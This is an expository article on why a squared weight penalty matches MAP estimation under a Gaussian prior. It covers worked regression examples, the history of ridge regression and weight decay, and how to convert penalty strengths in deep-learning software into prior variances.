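# Weight penalties as Gaussian priors in Bayesian learning

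## Penalties, priors and posteriors

A weight penalty is a term added to a model's training objective to discourage large weights. Weights are the model's adjustable numbers, such as the slope of a fitted line or the connection strengths in a neural network. The most common penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. The usual counterpart in neural networks is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step and is equivalent to the penalty under plain gradient descent.

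Bayesian statistics offers another way to express a preference for small weights. Before seeing any data, the modeller chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and then uses the data to update it to a new distribution, the posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian (the familiar bell curve) centred at zero, and the loss and the penalty meet certain conditions, the most probable weights under the posterior are exactly those that the squared penalty selects. The result doesn't describe the rest of the posterior.

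### A line through three points

Take three data points, with inputs x = −1, 0 and 1 and labels y = 0.7, 2.4 and 2.9. The model is a straight line, y = b + wx, and its two weights are the intercept b and the slope w. A training loss measures how badly a given line fits. Here it is half the summed squared error:

½ Σ (yᵢ − b − wxᵢ)² = 0.12 + 1.5(b − 2)² + (w − 1.1)²

The right-hand side is the same sum, rearranged to show that the best-fitting line has intercept 2, slope 1.1 and a loss of 0.12.

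The parabola y = 2.4 + 1.1x − 0.6x² passes through all three points, so its training loss is zero. Suppose that the labels really came from the line y = 2 + x, with random errors of −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. At x = 3, the true line gives 5, the fitted line gives 5.3 and the parabola gives 0.3. This is overfitting, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe as a fit so close to one data set that it fails on further observations. They note that modern neural networks usually have far more weights than training examples. Such models are overparameterised, and many different settings of their weights can fit the data exactly.

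A penalty limits the extra flexibility by adding ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ is the penalty strength, here 0.5. Most users leave the intercept out of the sum. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) give the usual reason in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, which is that the intercept depends on the average response and on how the inputs are centred, and has nothing to do with beliefs about how inputs affect the response. With the intercept unpenalised, the penalty changes the parabola's slope from 1.1 to 0.88 and its curvature from −0.6 to −0.34. The prediction at x = 3 rises from 0.3 to about 1.8, which is better but still poor. The same λ shrinks the slope by a fifth and the curvature by more than two fifths, because three points at these inputs determine a slope more firmly than a curvature.

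For the straight line, the penalised loss is (w − 1.1)² + 0.25w², plus terms without w. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2.5w = 2.2, so the slope is again 0.88.

### From squared error to likelihood

Nothing so far involves probability. It enters through an account of where the errors come from. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, ask the reader to imagine that the data really do come from a perfectly narrow line, and that each point misses it only because of a small vertical offset. The offsets come from a Gaussian with mean zero and known variance σ². The density of an offset e is then

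(2πσ²)^(−1/2) exp(−e²/2σ²)

For independent points the densities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The density of all the labels together, given the line, is therefore a constant times

exp(−Σ (yᵢ − b − wxᵢ)² / 2σ²)

This is the likelihood when treated as a function of b and w with the data held fixed. Its negative logarithm is the summed squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. So the line that minimises squared error also makes the observed labels most probable, whatever the value of σ².

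The noise variance starts to matter once there is a second term to weigh against the data. For the three points, let σ² = 0.25, which means a typical error of 0.5.

### Bayes' rule under a logarithm

Give the slope a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Its inverse a = 1/τ² is the prior precision. With τ² = 0.5, the prior puts about 95% of its probability on slopes between −1.4 and 1.4. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

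p(w | data) = p(data | w) p(w) / p(data)

The denominator does not contain w. Its job is to make the posterior integrate to one. Take the negative logarithm of both sides, and the product becomes a sum:

−log p(w | data) = Σ (yᵢ − b − wxᵢ)² / 2σ² + w² / 2τ² + constant

Multiplying through by σ² does not move the minimum, and it turns the right-hand side into

½ Σ (yᵢ − b − wxᵢ)² + ½ (σ²/τ²) w² + constant

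This is the penalised loss, with λ = σ²/τ². In the running example, λ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the strength used above. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of weights with the highest posterior density. Here the MAP slope is 0.88.

The argument applies to any loss L and penalty R, not only squared ones. Minimising L + R is the same as maximising exp(−L) × exp(−R), because this product equals exp(−(L + R)), which rises as L + R falls. If exp(−L) is treated as a likelihood and exp(−R) as a prior, the penalised fit is a MAP estimate. For example, the absolute-value (L1) penalty corresponds to a prior with a sharp point at zero.

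In the Gaussian case, the whole posterior is available in closed form, not just its peak. Completing the square in w shows that the posterior for the slope is Gaussian with mean 0.88 and variance 0.1. Its precision, or inverse variance, is 10, of which the three points contribute 8 (the sum of the squared inputs over σ²) and the prior contributes 2. The posterior mean is the average of the least-squares estimate, 1.1, and the prior mean, 0, with weights 8 and 2.

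That average also shows when the prior can be ignored. With τ² = 100 the slope would be 1.099, almost the same as the least-squares slope. Hogg and colleagues describe this situation when they write that, under an uninformative prior, the maximum-likelihood line comes extremely close to maximising the posterior. More data have a similar effect. Thirty points, ten at each of the same three inputs, would supply a precision of 80 against the prior's 2, so the prior would reduce the slope by only 2.4%.

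Langseth and colleagues call the zero-centred prior a statement of ignorance, a reasonable default that lowers variance but carries no information about which effects are real. They replace zero with coefficient values that large language models suggest. In the running example, a prior with mean 1.5 and the same variance would raise the slope to 1.18. The weight would not shrink, but its estimate would still vary less from one data set to the next than the least-squares slope.

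### When a loss is a likelihood

Converting L to a likelihood is valid only if L is a negative log-likelihood, up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Squared error meets this condition because the Gaussian density integrates to one over all possible labels wherever the line lies. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Arbel and colleagues point out that this is also a negative log-likelihood.

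Support vector machines use the hinge loss for two-class problems. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f, the loss is the larger of 1 − yf and zero. With this loss, exp(−loss) is not proportional to the probability of a label. If it were, its sum over the two labels would be the same for every output, but the sum is 0.74 at f = 0 and 1.14 at f = 1. One can still multiply exp(−loss) by a prior and study the resulting distribution over weights, often with a temperature that sets how strongly the loss counts, but that distribution does not follow from Bayes' rule and a model of how the labels arose.

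The scale factor causes most of the practical confusion. Authors differ in whether they halve the squared error, whether they sum or average it, and whether they divide it by the noise variance, but they write λ for whatever coefficient the penalty then has. All the versions below give a slope of 0.88 in the running example.

| Quantity minimised | Value of λ | Meaning of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the summed squared error + ½λw² | 0.5 | σ²/τ² |
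| Summed squared error + ½λw² | 1 | 2σ²/τ² |
| Mean squared error over n points + λw² | 0.167 | σ²/(nτ²) |
| Negative log-likelihood + ½λw² | 2 | 1/τ² |

Langseth and colleagues describe λ as the prior precision, which is correct for the last row. But they also describe their regression loss as the residual sum of squares, which, read literally, is the second row, where the precision is λ/(2σ²). The two precisions are equal only if σ² is one half. In the row with the mean squared error, a fixed prior corresponds to a λ proportional to 1/n, so keeping the same λ while collecting ten times the data makes the prior ten times as precise.

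### When a penalty is a prior

A probability density must integrate to one. The area under exp(−w²/2τ²) is finite, so dividing the function by that area makes it a density. Leaving a weight unpenalised corresponds to a flat prior over the whole real line. Statisticians call this prior improper because the area under it is infinite, so it cannot be normalised. With a flat prior on every weight, the MAP estimate reduces to maximum likelihood.

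According to Arbel and colleagues, Bayesians routinely use improper priors and accept them as long as the posterior is proper, meaning that it has a finite integral. However, an improper prior gives no usable predictions before the data arrive, and it interferes with Bayes factors, the ratios Bayesians use to compare models. In the running case, three points are enough to give the free intercept a proper posterior, a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/12.

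Without the two outer points, only the label at x = 0 remains, and it carries no information about the slope. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the slope is also flat, so it is not a proper distribution. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior for the slope is the same as the prior, which peaks at zero.

A penalised fit can have a unique solution even when no posterior exists. For example, the penalty w²/(1 + w²) never exceeds 1. With the single point at x = 0, the penalised loss has a unique minimum at w = 0. But exp(−penalty) is always greater than 1/e (about 0.37), so its integral over w is infinite. The point at x = 0 doesn't constrain the slope, so the integral is still infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, and the product can't be normalised into a posterior.

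### The peak and the rest of the posterior

Even when both conditions hold, the identity only equates the minimum of a function with the maximum of a density, and does not describe the rest of the posterior. Arbel and colleagues say that point estimates such as the MAP are not Bayesian in themselves, because averaging over the posterior is the distinguishing Bayesian step.

In the running case, averaging over the posterior leaves the central prediction at x = 3 unchanged but more than doubles its margin of error. The MAP line predicts 4.64, and a user who knows only that line would take the noise's standard deviation, 0.5, as the margin of error. The posterior also includes uncertainty about the weights. The intercept contributes a variance of 0.083 and the slope contributes 0.9 (nine times 0.1, because x = 3). Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives a total of 1.23, or a standard deviation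 of 1.1.

The central prediction is the same only because the model is linear in its weights and the posterior is Gaussian, so its peak and mean coincide. If we wanted to estimate the square of the slope instead, plugging in the MAP estimate would give 0.77, while the posterior mean of w² is 0.87. Neural networks multiply weights from one layer by weights from the next and pass the results through nonlinear functions, so their average prediction generally differs from the prediction at the posterior's peak.

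The peak also depends on how the modeller parameterises the weights. Replacing the slope w with u = eʷ leaves every probability statement about the line unchanged, but the density of u peaks at a value that corresponds to a slope of 0.78. The penalised loss is smallest at a slope of 0.88 with either variable. The match between penalty and prior therefore holds for the weights in which the prior is Gaussian, and a change of variables like this one breaks it.

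A penalty alone does not determine the prior. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, Gribonval (2011) argues that this is one of several acceptable Bayesian interpretations. When a signal has added Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior also solves some penalised least-squares problem, but the penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior. Minimising a penalised loss may therefore give the posterior mode under one prior or the posterior mean under another.

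The algebra leaves open two questions that have shaped the history of the subject. One is whether prediction requires the whole posterior or only its peak. In the three-point example, the answer affects only the margin of error. In a network with a million weights, it could affect every prediction, and averaging over the posterior is far harder than finding a minimum of the penalized loss.

The other question is whether the penalty strength that predicts best is also the one that describes the weights. If slopes really came from a Gaussian with variance 0.5, then λ = 0.5 would give the smallest squared error on average over slopes and data sets. But the true slope in the running example is 1. Over repeated draws of the noise, the mean squared error of the estimated slope is then 0.125 with least squares, 0.120 with λ = 0.5, and 0.111 with λ = 0.25. Had the true slope been 2, λ = 0.5 would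 have raised the error to 0.24. In practice nobody knows the true slope, and most people choose λ by cross-validation, which means holding out parts of the data in turn and keeping the strength that predicts the held-out parts best. Langseth and colleagues do so too, a few pages after identifying λ with the precision of a prior. A λ chosen this way may or may not reflect how large the weights are.

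## Ridge regression and smoothing, 1962 to 1978

In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, as in the three-point example, the penalised fit is both the mean and the peak of the posterior. But most of the people who introduced the penalty in the 1960s were not looking for a prior.

### Where the penalty came from

In *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963), the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov dealt with problems that lack a unique solution, or whose solution changes wildly when the data change slightly. Recovering a sharp signal from a blurred recording is an example, because very different signals can produce almost the same recording. To get a stable answer, he minimised the misfit to the data plus a multiple of the solution's size or roughness. This method does not require a probability distribution over solutions. One rule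 for setting the multiple, which the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia credits to Morozov in 1966, is to make the misfit as large as the known measurement error.

Arthur Hoerl proposed the penalty for regression in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard (1970) worked out its theory in *Ridge Regression*. They were concerned with correlated inputs. When two variables in a chemical process rise and fall together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and least squares tends to give weights that are too large, sometimes with the wrong sign. Such errors may be tolerable in forecasting, but Hoerl and Kennard had in mind engineers who wanted to control and optimise a process and so needed each weight to make physical sense.

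In *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (1972), Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith started from a prior. They argued that analysts typically know something about the weights in advance and can use it to improve on least squares. They had in mind a kind of symmetry called exchangeability, which means that the analyst's beliefs would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels on the weights. Independent Gaussian priors with a common variance satisfy this condition. Exchangeability is often reasonable only after rescaling the inputs to comparable units, and Lindley and Smith warned repeatedly that in some problems it is not reasonable at all.

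George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba worked on a fourth problem, drawing a smooth curve through noisy points, and their 1970 result concerns functions.

### The posterior for linear regression

Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per training example and one column per weight, and let y be the vector of labels. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². The negative log posterior has the same form as for a single slope:

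−log p(w | y) = ‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² + ‖w‖²/2τ² + constant

With λ = σ²/τ² as before, the terms that contain w are

(1/2σ²) [wᵀ(XᵀX + λI)w − 2wᵀXᵀy] + constant

Completing the square turns this into

(1/2σ²) (w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ) + constant, with ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

which is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density. Its mean is ŵ and its covariance is σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. A Gaussian density is symmetric about its highest point, so the peak and the mean coincide.

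The vector ŵ is also Hoerl and Kennard's ridge estimate, with k in place of λ. In a short passage of their paper, they describe each ridge estimate as the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/k. For readers who dislike treating the weights as random, they offer a description in terms of constraints instead.

The derivation assumes both variances are known. If the analyst has to infer them along with the weights, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Lindley and Smith found that the integrals for its mean had no closed form, so they used the mode as an approximation.

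For a single weight, the matrices become numbers. One training example with x = 2 and y = 3 gives Σx² = 4 and Σxy = 6. Let σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5. The least squares estimate is 6/4 = 1.5. With the prior, λ = 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate falls to 6/(4 + 2) = 1.0. The posterior variance is 1/6, so about 95% of the posterior lies between 0.2 and 1.8. Under a flat prior, the variance would be 1/4.

λ alone does not determine that margin of error, because it fixes only the ratio of the variances σ² and τ². With σ² = 4 and τ² = 2, λ and the estimate are the same as before, but the posterior variance is 2/3 and the margin of error is twice as wide.

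### Shrinkage along each direction

With several weights, the penalty does not shrink them all by the same fraction. The singular value decomposition, X = UDVᵀ, makes the pattern visible. It rotates the weights onto perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, chosen so that the regression splits into separate one-weight problems. The singular value dⱼ measures how much the inputs vary along vⱼ, and dⱼ² takes the place of Σx². The ridge estimate along vⱼ is therefore the least-squares estimate multiplied by

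dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

and the posterior variance is σ²/(dⱼ² + λ). In the one-weight example the factor is 4/6, which takes 1.5 to 1.0.

The correlated inputs that concerned Hoerl and Kennard correspond to small singular values. Take two inputs with a correlation of 0.98, each scaled to have a sum of squares of 1. The squared singular value d² is 1.98 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0.02 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Suppose that least squares gives weights of 4 and −2, which have a sum of 2 and a difference of 6. A penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks the sum by 5% and the difference by 83%, so the weights become 1.45 and 0.45. The summed squared error rises by only 0.26, about a quarter of what the noise contributes per example if σ² = 1.

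In a direction where the inputs do not vary, d = 0 and the shrinkage factor is zero. The posterior variance there is σ²/λ = τ², equal to the prior variance. Least squares has no unique answer in such a direction, so statisticians usually imposed extra constraints on the weights. Lindley and Smith pointed out that Bayesians do not need these constraints, because a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior.

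### Penalties on combinations of weights

The same algebra applies to any quadratic penalty ½λwᵀΩw, where Ω is a symmetric matrix for which the penalty is never negative. If Ω is invertible, the matching prior has covariance τ²Ω⁻¹, and Ω replaces the identity matrix in the formulas for the posterior mean and covariance. A diagonal Ω gives each weight its own penalty strength. Hoerl and Kennard also considered a separate strength for each singular direction, which is equivalent to a prior that generally correlates the original weights.

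If Ω does not penalise some direction, the prior is flat along that direction and therefore improper, like the prior on an unpenalised intercept. The posterior is still proper if XᵀX + λΩ is invertible, which requires the data to determine the coefficients along every unpenalised direction.

Lindley and Smith considered weights that are assumed to be similar to each other but not necessarily near zero. They gave the weights a common mean and put a flat prior on that mean, which is equivalent to penalising the squared distance of each weight from the average weight. For the two correlated inputs, this penalty with λ = 0.1 leaves the sum of the weights at 2 and still shrinks their difference to 1, giving weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

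Lindley and Smith also reported a test on real data by Novick, Jackson, Thayer and Cole, who predicted students' grades at 22 American colleges from four test scores, with a separate regression for each college. The Bayesian version pulled each college's weights towards the average over colleges. Both this version and ordinary least squares used data from 1968 to predict grades in 1969. With all the data, the prior lowered the mean squared error only from 0.5596 to 0.5502. With a random quarter of the data, it lowered the error from 0.6208 to 0.5603, almost the level least squares reached with all the data. The prior helped most where data were scarce, as the formula predicts, though Lindley and Smith cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from one study.

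Smoothing works the same way, with the heights of a curve as the weights. For the three labels from the previous section, 0.7, 2.4 and 2.9 at x = −1, 0 and 1, we can fit a separate height at each input and favour smooth curves by penalising the square of the second difference, f₁ − 2f₂ + f₃, which is zero for any straight line. The labels have a second difference of −1.2. With λ = 0.5, the fitted heights are 0.85, 2.10 and 3.05, whose second difference is −0.3. As λ grows, the heights approach the least-squares line, 0.9, 2.0 and 3.1. The prior is Gaussian on the second difference and flat on the level and slope.

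A smoothing spline, the continuous version, is the curve that minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the integral of its squared second derivative. Kimeldorf and Wahba showed in 1970 that this curve is also a posterior mean, under a prior that treats the unknown curve as a random process. In 1978 Wahba gave the straight-line part of the curve a flat prior, as in the three-point case.

### Gaussian processes and kernel ridge regression

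A prior over weights is also a prior over functions. Suppose the model is f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, where φ(x) is a list of features computed from the input, such as x, x² and x³. If the weights are Gaussian, the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so f is a Gaussian process. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is τ²k(x, x′), where the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) measures the similarity between the features of the two inputs.

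The posterior mean depends on the features only through this kernel. To see why, let the rows of X be the training examples' features and use the identity

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix XXᵀ contains the kernel between every pair of training inputs; call it K. Let k(x) be the vector of kernels between a new input x and the training inputs. The prediction is then

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

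The matrix to invert has one row per training example, and the formula works for any number of features, even infinitely many. In the one-weight example, the single training point gives K = 2 × 2 = 4. The kernel between x = 1 and the training point is 1 × 2 = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3/(4 + 2) = 1, as before.

Kernel ridge regression gives the same formula without a prior. It minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the function's squared norm, over a space of functions defined by the kernel and called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. Any candidate function is a combination of kernels centred on the training inputs plus a remainder perpendicular to them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it adds to the norm without improving the fit. The best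 function therefore has no remainder, and solving for the combination gives the formula above. The paper averages the loss over n examples and uses the kernel itself as the Gaussian process's covariance, so the two methods match when the penalty is σ²/n. In the summed form used here, that is λ = σ²/τ² with τ² = 1. The paper credits the equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba.

When kernel ridge regression searches an infinite-dimensional space, a function drawn from the corresponding Gaussian prior almost never belongs to that space, although the posterior mean always does. The squared norm in the penalty is a sum over the function's independent coordinates, each divided by its prior standard deviation and then squared. Each coordinate of a random draw therefore adds 1 on average, and with infinitely many coordinates the norm is infinite with probability one.

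Kanagawa and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by comparing how fast the two methods learn with Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness. With one input and a kernel whose space has smoothness 2 (roughly, two derivatives), draws from the prior have smoothness of about 1.5. If the true function also has smoothness 1.5, kernel ridge regression attains the best possible rate, with a squared error that falls as n^(−3/4), when λ in the summed form stays constant, as a fixed prior implies. If the true function is rougher than the prior's draws, λ has to fall as data accumulate, and if it is somewhat smoother, λ has to rise. The method can learn functions outside the space it searches because functions inside that space can approximate them.

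Kanagawa and colleagues also interpret the posterior variance without using probability. At a new input, the square root of the sum of the posterior variance and the noise variance is the largest error that kernel ridge regression can make over all combinations of function and noise with a norm of at most 1. A user who rejects the prior can still compute the Bayesian margin of error and read it as a worst case.

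### Lower error without a prior

Hoerl and Kennard's main argument treats the true weights as fixed and considers repeated draws of the noise. Let αⱼ be the true weight along direction vⱼ. The total mean squared error of the ridge estimate is

σ² Σ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)² + λ² Σ αⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)²

The first term is the variance of the estimate, and the second is its squared bias. At λ = 0, the first term falls at a rate of 2σ² Σ 1/dⱼ⁴, while the second has a slope of zero because it contains a factor of λ². A small enough penalty therefore removes more variance than it adds squared bias. The error keeps falling at least until λ reaches σ² divided by the largest αⱼ². This existence theorem requires all the singular values to be positive, but it does not require Gaussian noise or a prior. Hoerl and Kennard stated that the result extends to a separate penalty for each direction, and *The existence theorem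 in general ridge regression* (1988) supplied the proof.

In *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2008) reject another of Hoerl and Kennard's justifications for ridge regression, that it gives the least-squares solution among weight vectors of a fixed length. The existence theorem does not rely on this claim.

For the one-weight example, the error is (4 + λ²w²)/(4 + λ)², where w is now the true weight:

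| True weight | Least squares | λ = 2 | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.25 | 0.235 |

Some positive λ helps in both rows, but λ = 2 more than doubles the error when the true weight is 2. Lecture slides from Duke University give Goldstein and Smith's condition for ridge to beat least squares along a direction, αⱼ² < σ²(2/λ + 1/dⱼ²). With λ = 2 here, that means w² < 1.25. The condition is easy to meet when dⱼ is small, which is why ridge helps most with correlated inputs.

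The theorem thus holds without any belief about the weights, but using it requires choosing a λ, and the safe range depends on how large the weights are. Hoerl and Kennard conceded this but replied that weights are never unbounded in practice, and they concluded that using a biased estimator "implies some prior bound on the regression vector". Later frequentist work removed the need for a bound. Casella, in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation* (1980), credits Strawderman and Thisted with developing ridge estimators whose expected error never exceeds that of least squares, whatever the true weights. These estimators must let λ vary with the data, because under any fixed λ the bias grows without limit as the true weights grow.

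The Bayesian choice, λ = σ²/τ², gives the smallest average error when the weights come from the prior. It also does so for non-Gaussian weights if w² averages τ² over many problems, because the one-weight error depends on the true weight only through w². With τ² = 0.5, the smallest average error is 1/6, the same as the posterior variance. If the weights do follow the Gaussian prior, w² < 1.25 in about 89% of problems, and in those problems λ = 2 does better than least squares.

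The best λ for a fixed set of weights also depends on the weights' direction. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, simulated ten data points with five inputs and placed the true weights along each principal direction of the inputs in turn. The λ that minimised prediction error changed with the direction, although the weights' length stayed the same. In larger simulations, the error curve sometimes had more than one local minimum. In isolated cases their algorithm's λ was far from the best one, but the resulting error was within one part in ten thousand of the minimum.

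The frequentist reading explains why ridge can work for people whose prior is wrong, or who have none: when the data barely determine a direction, almost any shrinkage removes more variance than it adds bias. It doesn't provide a measure of how uncertain the resulting weights are given the data, or a reason why one penalty matrix Ω should suit a problem better than another. The Bayesian reading provides both, though they are only as good as the assumed variances. It also gives λ a meaning that can be checked against the weights in similar problems.

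The two readings can also lead to different penalties on the same data. Hoerl and Kennard plotted every weight against λ, in what they called a ridge trace, and looked for the value at which the weights stabilised. For a regression with ten inputs they chose 0.25. Lindley and Smith reanalysed the example with a prior centred on the average weight, estimated both variances from the data and obtained 0.039. The weight on the fifth input was −0.469 under least squares, −0.289 in Lindley and Smith's analysis and −0.040 in Hoerl and Kennard's.

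## Weight decay and the Gibbs posterior, 1987 to 1992

The squared penalty in ridge regression came from a formula for the best weights, whereas in neural networks it came from a rule for changing weights during training, first used to make trained networks easier to interpret. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the people who completed the statement. After each weight change, Hinton reduced every weight by 0.2%, which he called weight decay. Under this rule, a weight that does nothing to lower the error shrinks towards zero. A useful weight settles where the shrinkage balances the error gradient, so its final size indicates how much it helps.

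Hinton noted that the rule is equivalent to adding the sum of the squared weights to the error. The gradient of ½λ‖w‖² is λw, so gradient descent with step size ε on the penalised loss gives

w ← (1 − ελ)w − ε∇L(w)

Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ελ and then moves them down the gradient of the data loss L. Hinton used a step size of 0.01 and carried over 0.9 of each step into the next, which multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by ten. A weight stops moving when the decay per step, 0.002w, equals 0.1 times the downhill gradient, so λ is about 0.02. If the errors are Gaussian, the prior variance is then 50 times the noise variance.

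He also reported that, as a side effect, two units sometimes learned nearly the same weights, each half as large as a single unit would need, because two weights of w/2 have half the sum of squares of one weight w. A Gaussian prior likewise has a higher density when the same total is split among several weights.

### From readable weights to better predictions

Three years later, in the review *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton (1989) changed the emphasis, recommending weight decay as a way to improve predictions on new cases. He described the penalty as an "a priori bias" towards models without too many strong interactions between variables. Elsewhere in the review, he credited Richard Golden with showing that minimising squared error is maximum likelihood under Gaussian errors. Treating the penalty as a prior and squared error as a likelihood gives the correspondence between penalised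 fits and MAP estimates.

In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz tried to explain why weight decay works. They cited a 1987 paper by Hinton for the observation that it does, and complained that few people had noticed. They mainly analyzed a linear network that learns from a "teacher", another linear network with fixed weights. When there are fewer examples than weights, the inputs do not vary in some directions of weight space, so the data loss has no gradient there. The weight components in those directions keep their initial values without decay, but with decay of any strength λ > 0 they shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time. A tiny λ therefore leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

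Krogh and Hertz then added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's labels and averaged the error over random teacher weights. The best λ was σ² divided by the mean squared teacher weight, whatever the spread of the inputs. This is the ridge result λ = σ²/τ², with the mean squared teacher weight as τ².

Krogh and Hertz could analyze nonlinear networks only by approximating them as linear near an exact fit. They conceded that nobody could prove that the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly is the best in general, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead. They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of pronouncing English text, using a network of about 8,400 weights trained on 400 to 5,000 words. With λ = 0.00008, the squared error on 1,000 other words fell clearly, and the share of wrong phonemes fell by less. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave much the same curves, so the benefit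 did not depend on a precise choice of λ.

### A distribution over networks

Around 1989, several groups began to describe training by a probability distribution over all the weights a network might have, rather than by the single set of weights that gradient descent reaches. In *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989) required that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood. In the 1990 version, they concluded that this requirement leads to a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe a system at a fixed temperature.

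For independent examples, the total error L is the sum of the individual errors, and the likelihood is the product of the individual likelihoods. If the likelihood depends on the weights only through L, the function relating them must turn sums into products. The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, so the likelihood is proportional to exp(−βL) for some positive number β. With squared error, this is the Gaussian likelihood from before, and β sets the noise variance.

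Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, reached the same distribution without statistical mechanics. Suppose we know a prior p₀(w) and the average error that training reaches. Among all distributions q with that average error, choose the one that departs least from the prior, as measured by the relative entropy ∫ q log(q/p₀) dw. With β as the Lagrange multiplier for the average error, the condition for a minimum is

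log(q/p₀) + βL + constant = 0

so q is proportional to p₀ exp(−βL). This argument needs no model of how the labels arose.

Their simplest example estimates a constant from noisy measurements, with a Gaussian prior. They set β from the user's target training error, which amounts to assuming a noise variance equal to that error. If the prior is so narrow that the few available measurements cannot shift the estimate, the best target error is the squared distance from the prior mean to the true constant, minus the real noise variance. For a prior mean of 0, a true value of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the target should be 3. Training to a lower error would make the predictions too confident, because the assumed noise variance must also account for the error in the prior mean.

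Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated the training procedure as random, with a temperature T that characterises the resulting distribution of networks. T therefore need not be related to noise in the labels.

Wray Buntine and Andreas Weigend in 1991, and David MacKay in 1992, started instead from Bayes' rule. They interpreted the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior and approximated the posterior near a peak with a Gaussian, which gave error bars for a network's predictions. MacKay wrote the training objective with one coefficient for the data error and another for the squared weights. In the notation used here, these are 1/σ² and the prior precision a, and the penalty strength λ is their ratio, aσ².

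### Converting a penalty strength into a prior scale

With a Gaussian prior, the Gibbs posterior is

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − ½a‖w‖²)

Here a = 1/τ² is the prior precision, T = 1/β is the temperature, and L is half the summed squared error unless stated otherwise. Taking β out as a common factor gives

exp(−β[L(w) + ½(a/β)‖w‖²])

The bracketed expression is the penalised loss, with penalty strength λ = a/β = aT. The Gibbs posterior peaks at the weights that minimise this loss. Any prior scale gives the same fit if the temperature T varies as 1/a.

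For squared error, setting T = σ² turns exp(−L/T) into the Gaussian likelihood, and the penalty strength becomes λ = σ²/τ², as in ridge regression. Every temperature therefore corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference under some noise variance, though perhaps not the true one.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for the prior precision, so its experiments with λ = 1 and T = 0.1 have a = 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022) also uses λ for the precision, but it includes the penalty in the loss with its coefficient divided by β. Multiplying the whole loss by β cancels that factor, so the prior is the same at every temperature.

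A more common source of error is that deep learning software usually averages the loss over the n training examples, and most users never multiply it by n to recover the sum. Let c be the coefficient that the user sets. The temperature T always refers to the summed loss, which is half the summed squared error or, in the last row of the table, the summed cross-entropy.

| Quantity minimised | λ | a | τ² for c = 10⁻⁵, n = 50,000, T = 1 |
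|---|---|---|---|
| Half the summed squared error + ½c‖w‖² | c | c/T | 100,000 |
| Summed squared error + ½c‖w‖² | c/2 | c/(2T) | 200,000 |
| Half the mean squared error + ½c‖w‖² | nc | nc/T | 2 |
| Mean squared error + ½c‖w‖² | nc/2 | nc/(2T) | 4 |
| Mean squared error + c‖w‖² | nc | nc/T | 2 |
| Mean cross-entropy + ½c‖w‖² | nc | nc/T | 2 |

We can check the third row by multiplying the objective by n, which makes the loss L and the penalty ½nc‖w‖². With T = 1, the prior precision is 50,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.5, so the prior variance is 2. When training uses small random batches, n is still the size of the whole data set, because the batch average estimates the average over all examples.

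A variance of 2 is a loose prior in a wide network. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, weights drawn from this prior would give a total of around ±45, while the usual random starting weights give around ±1.

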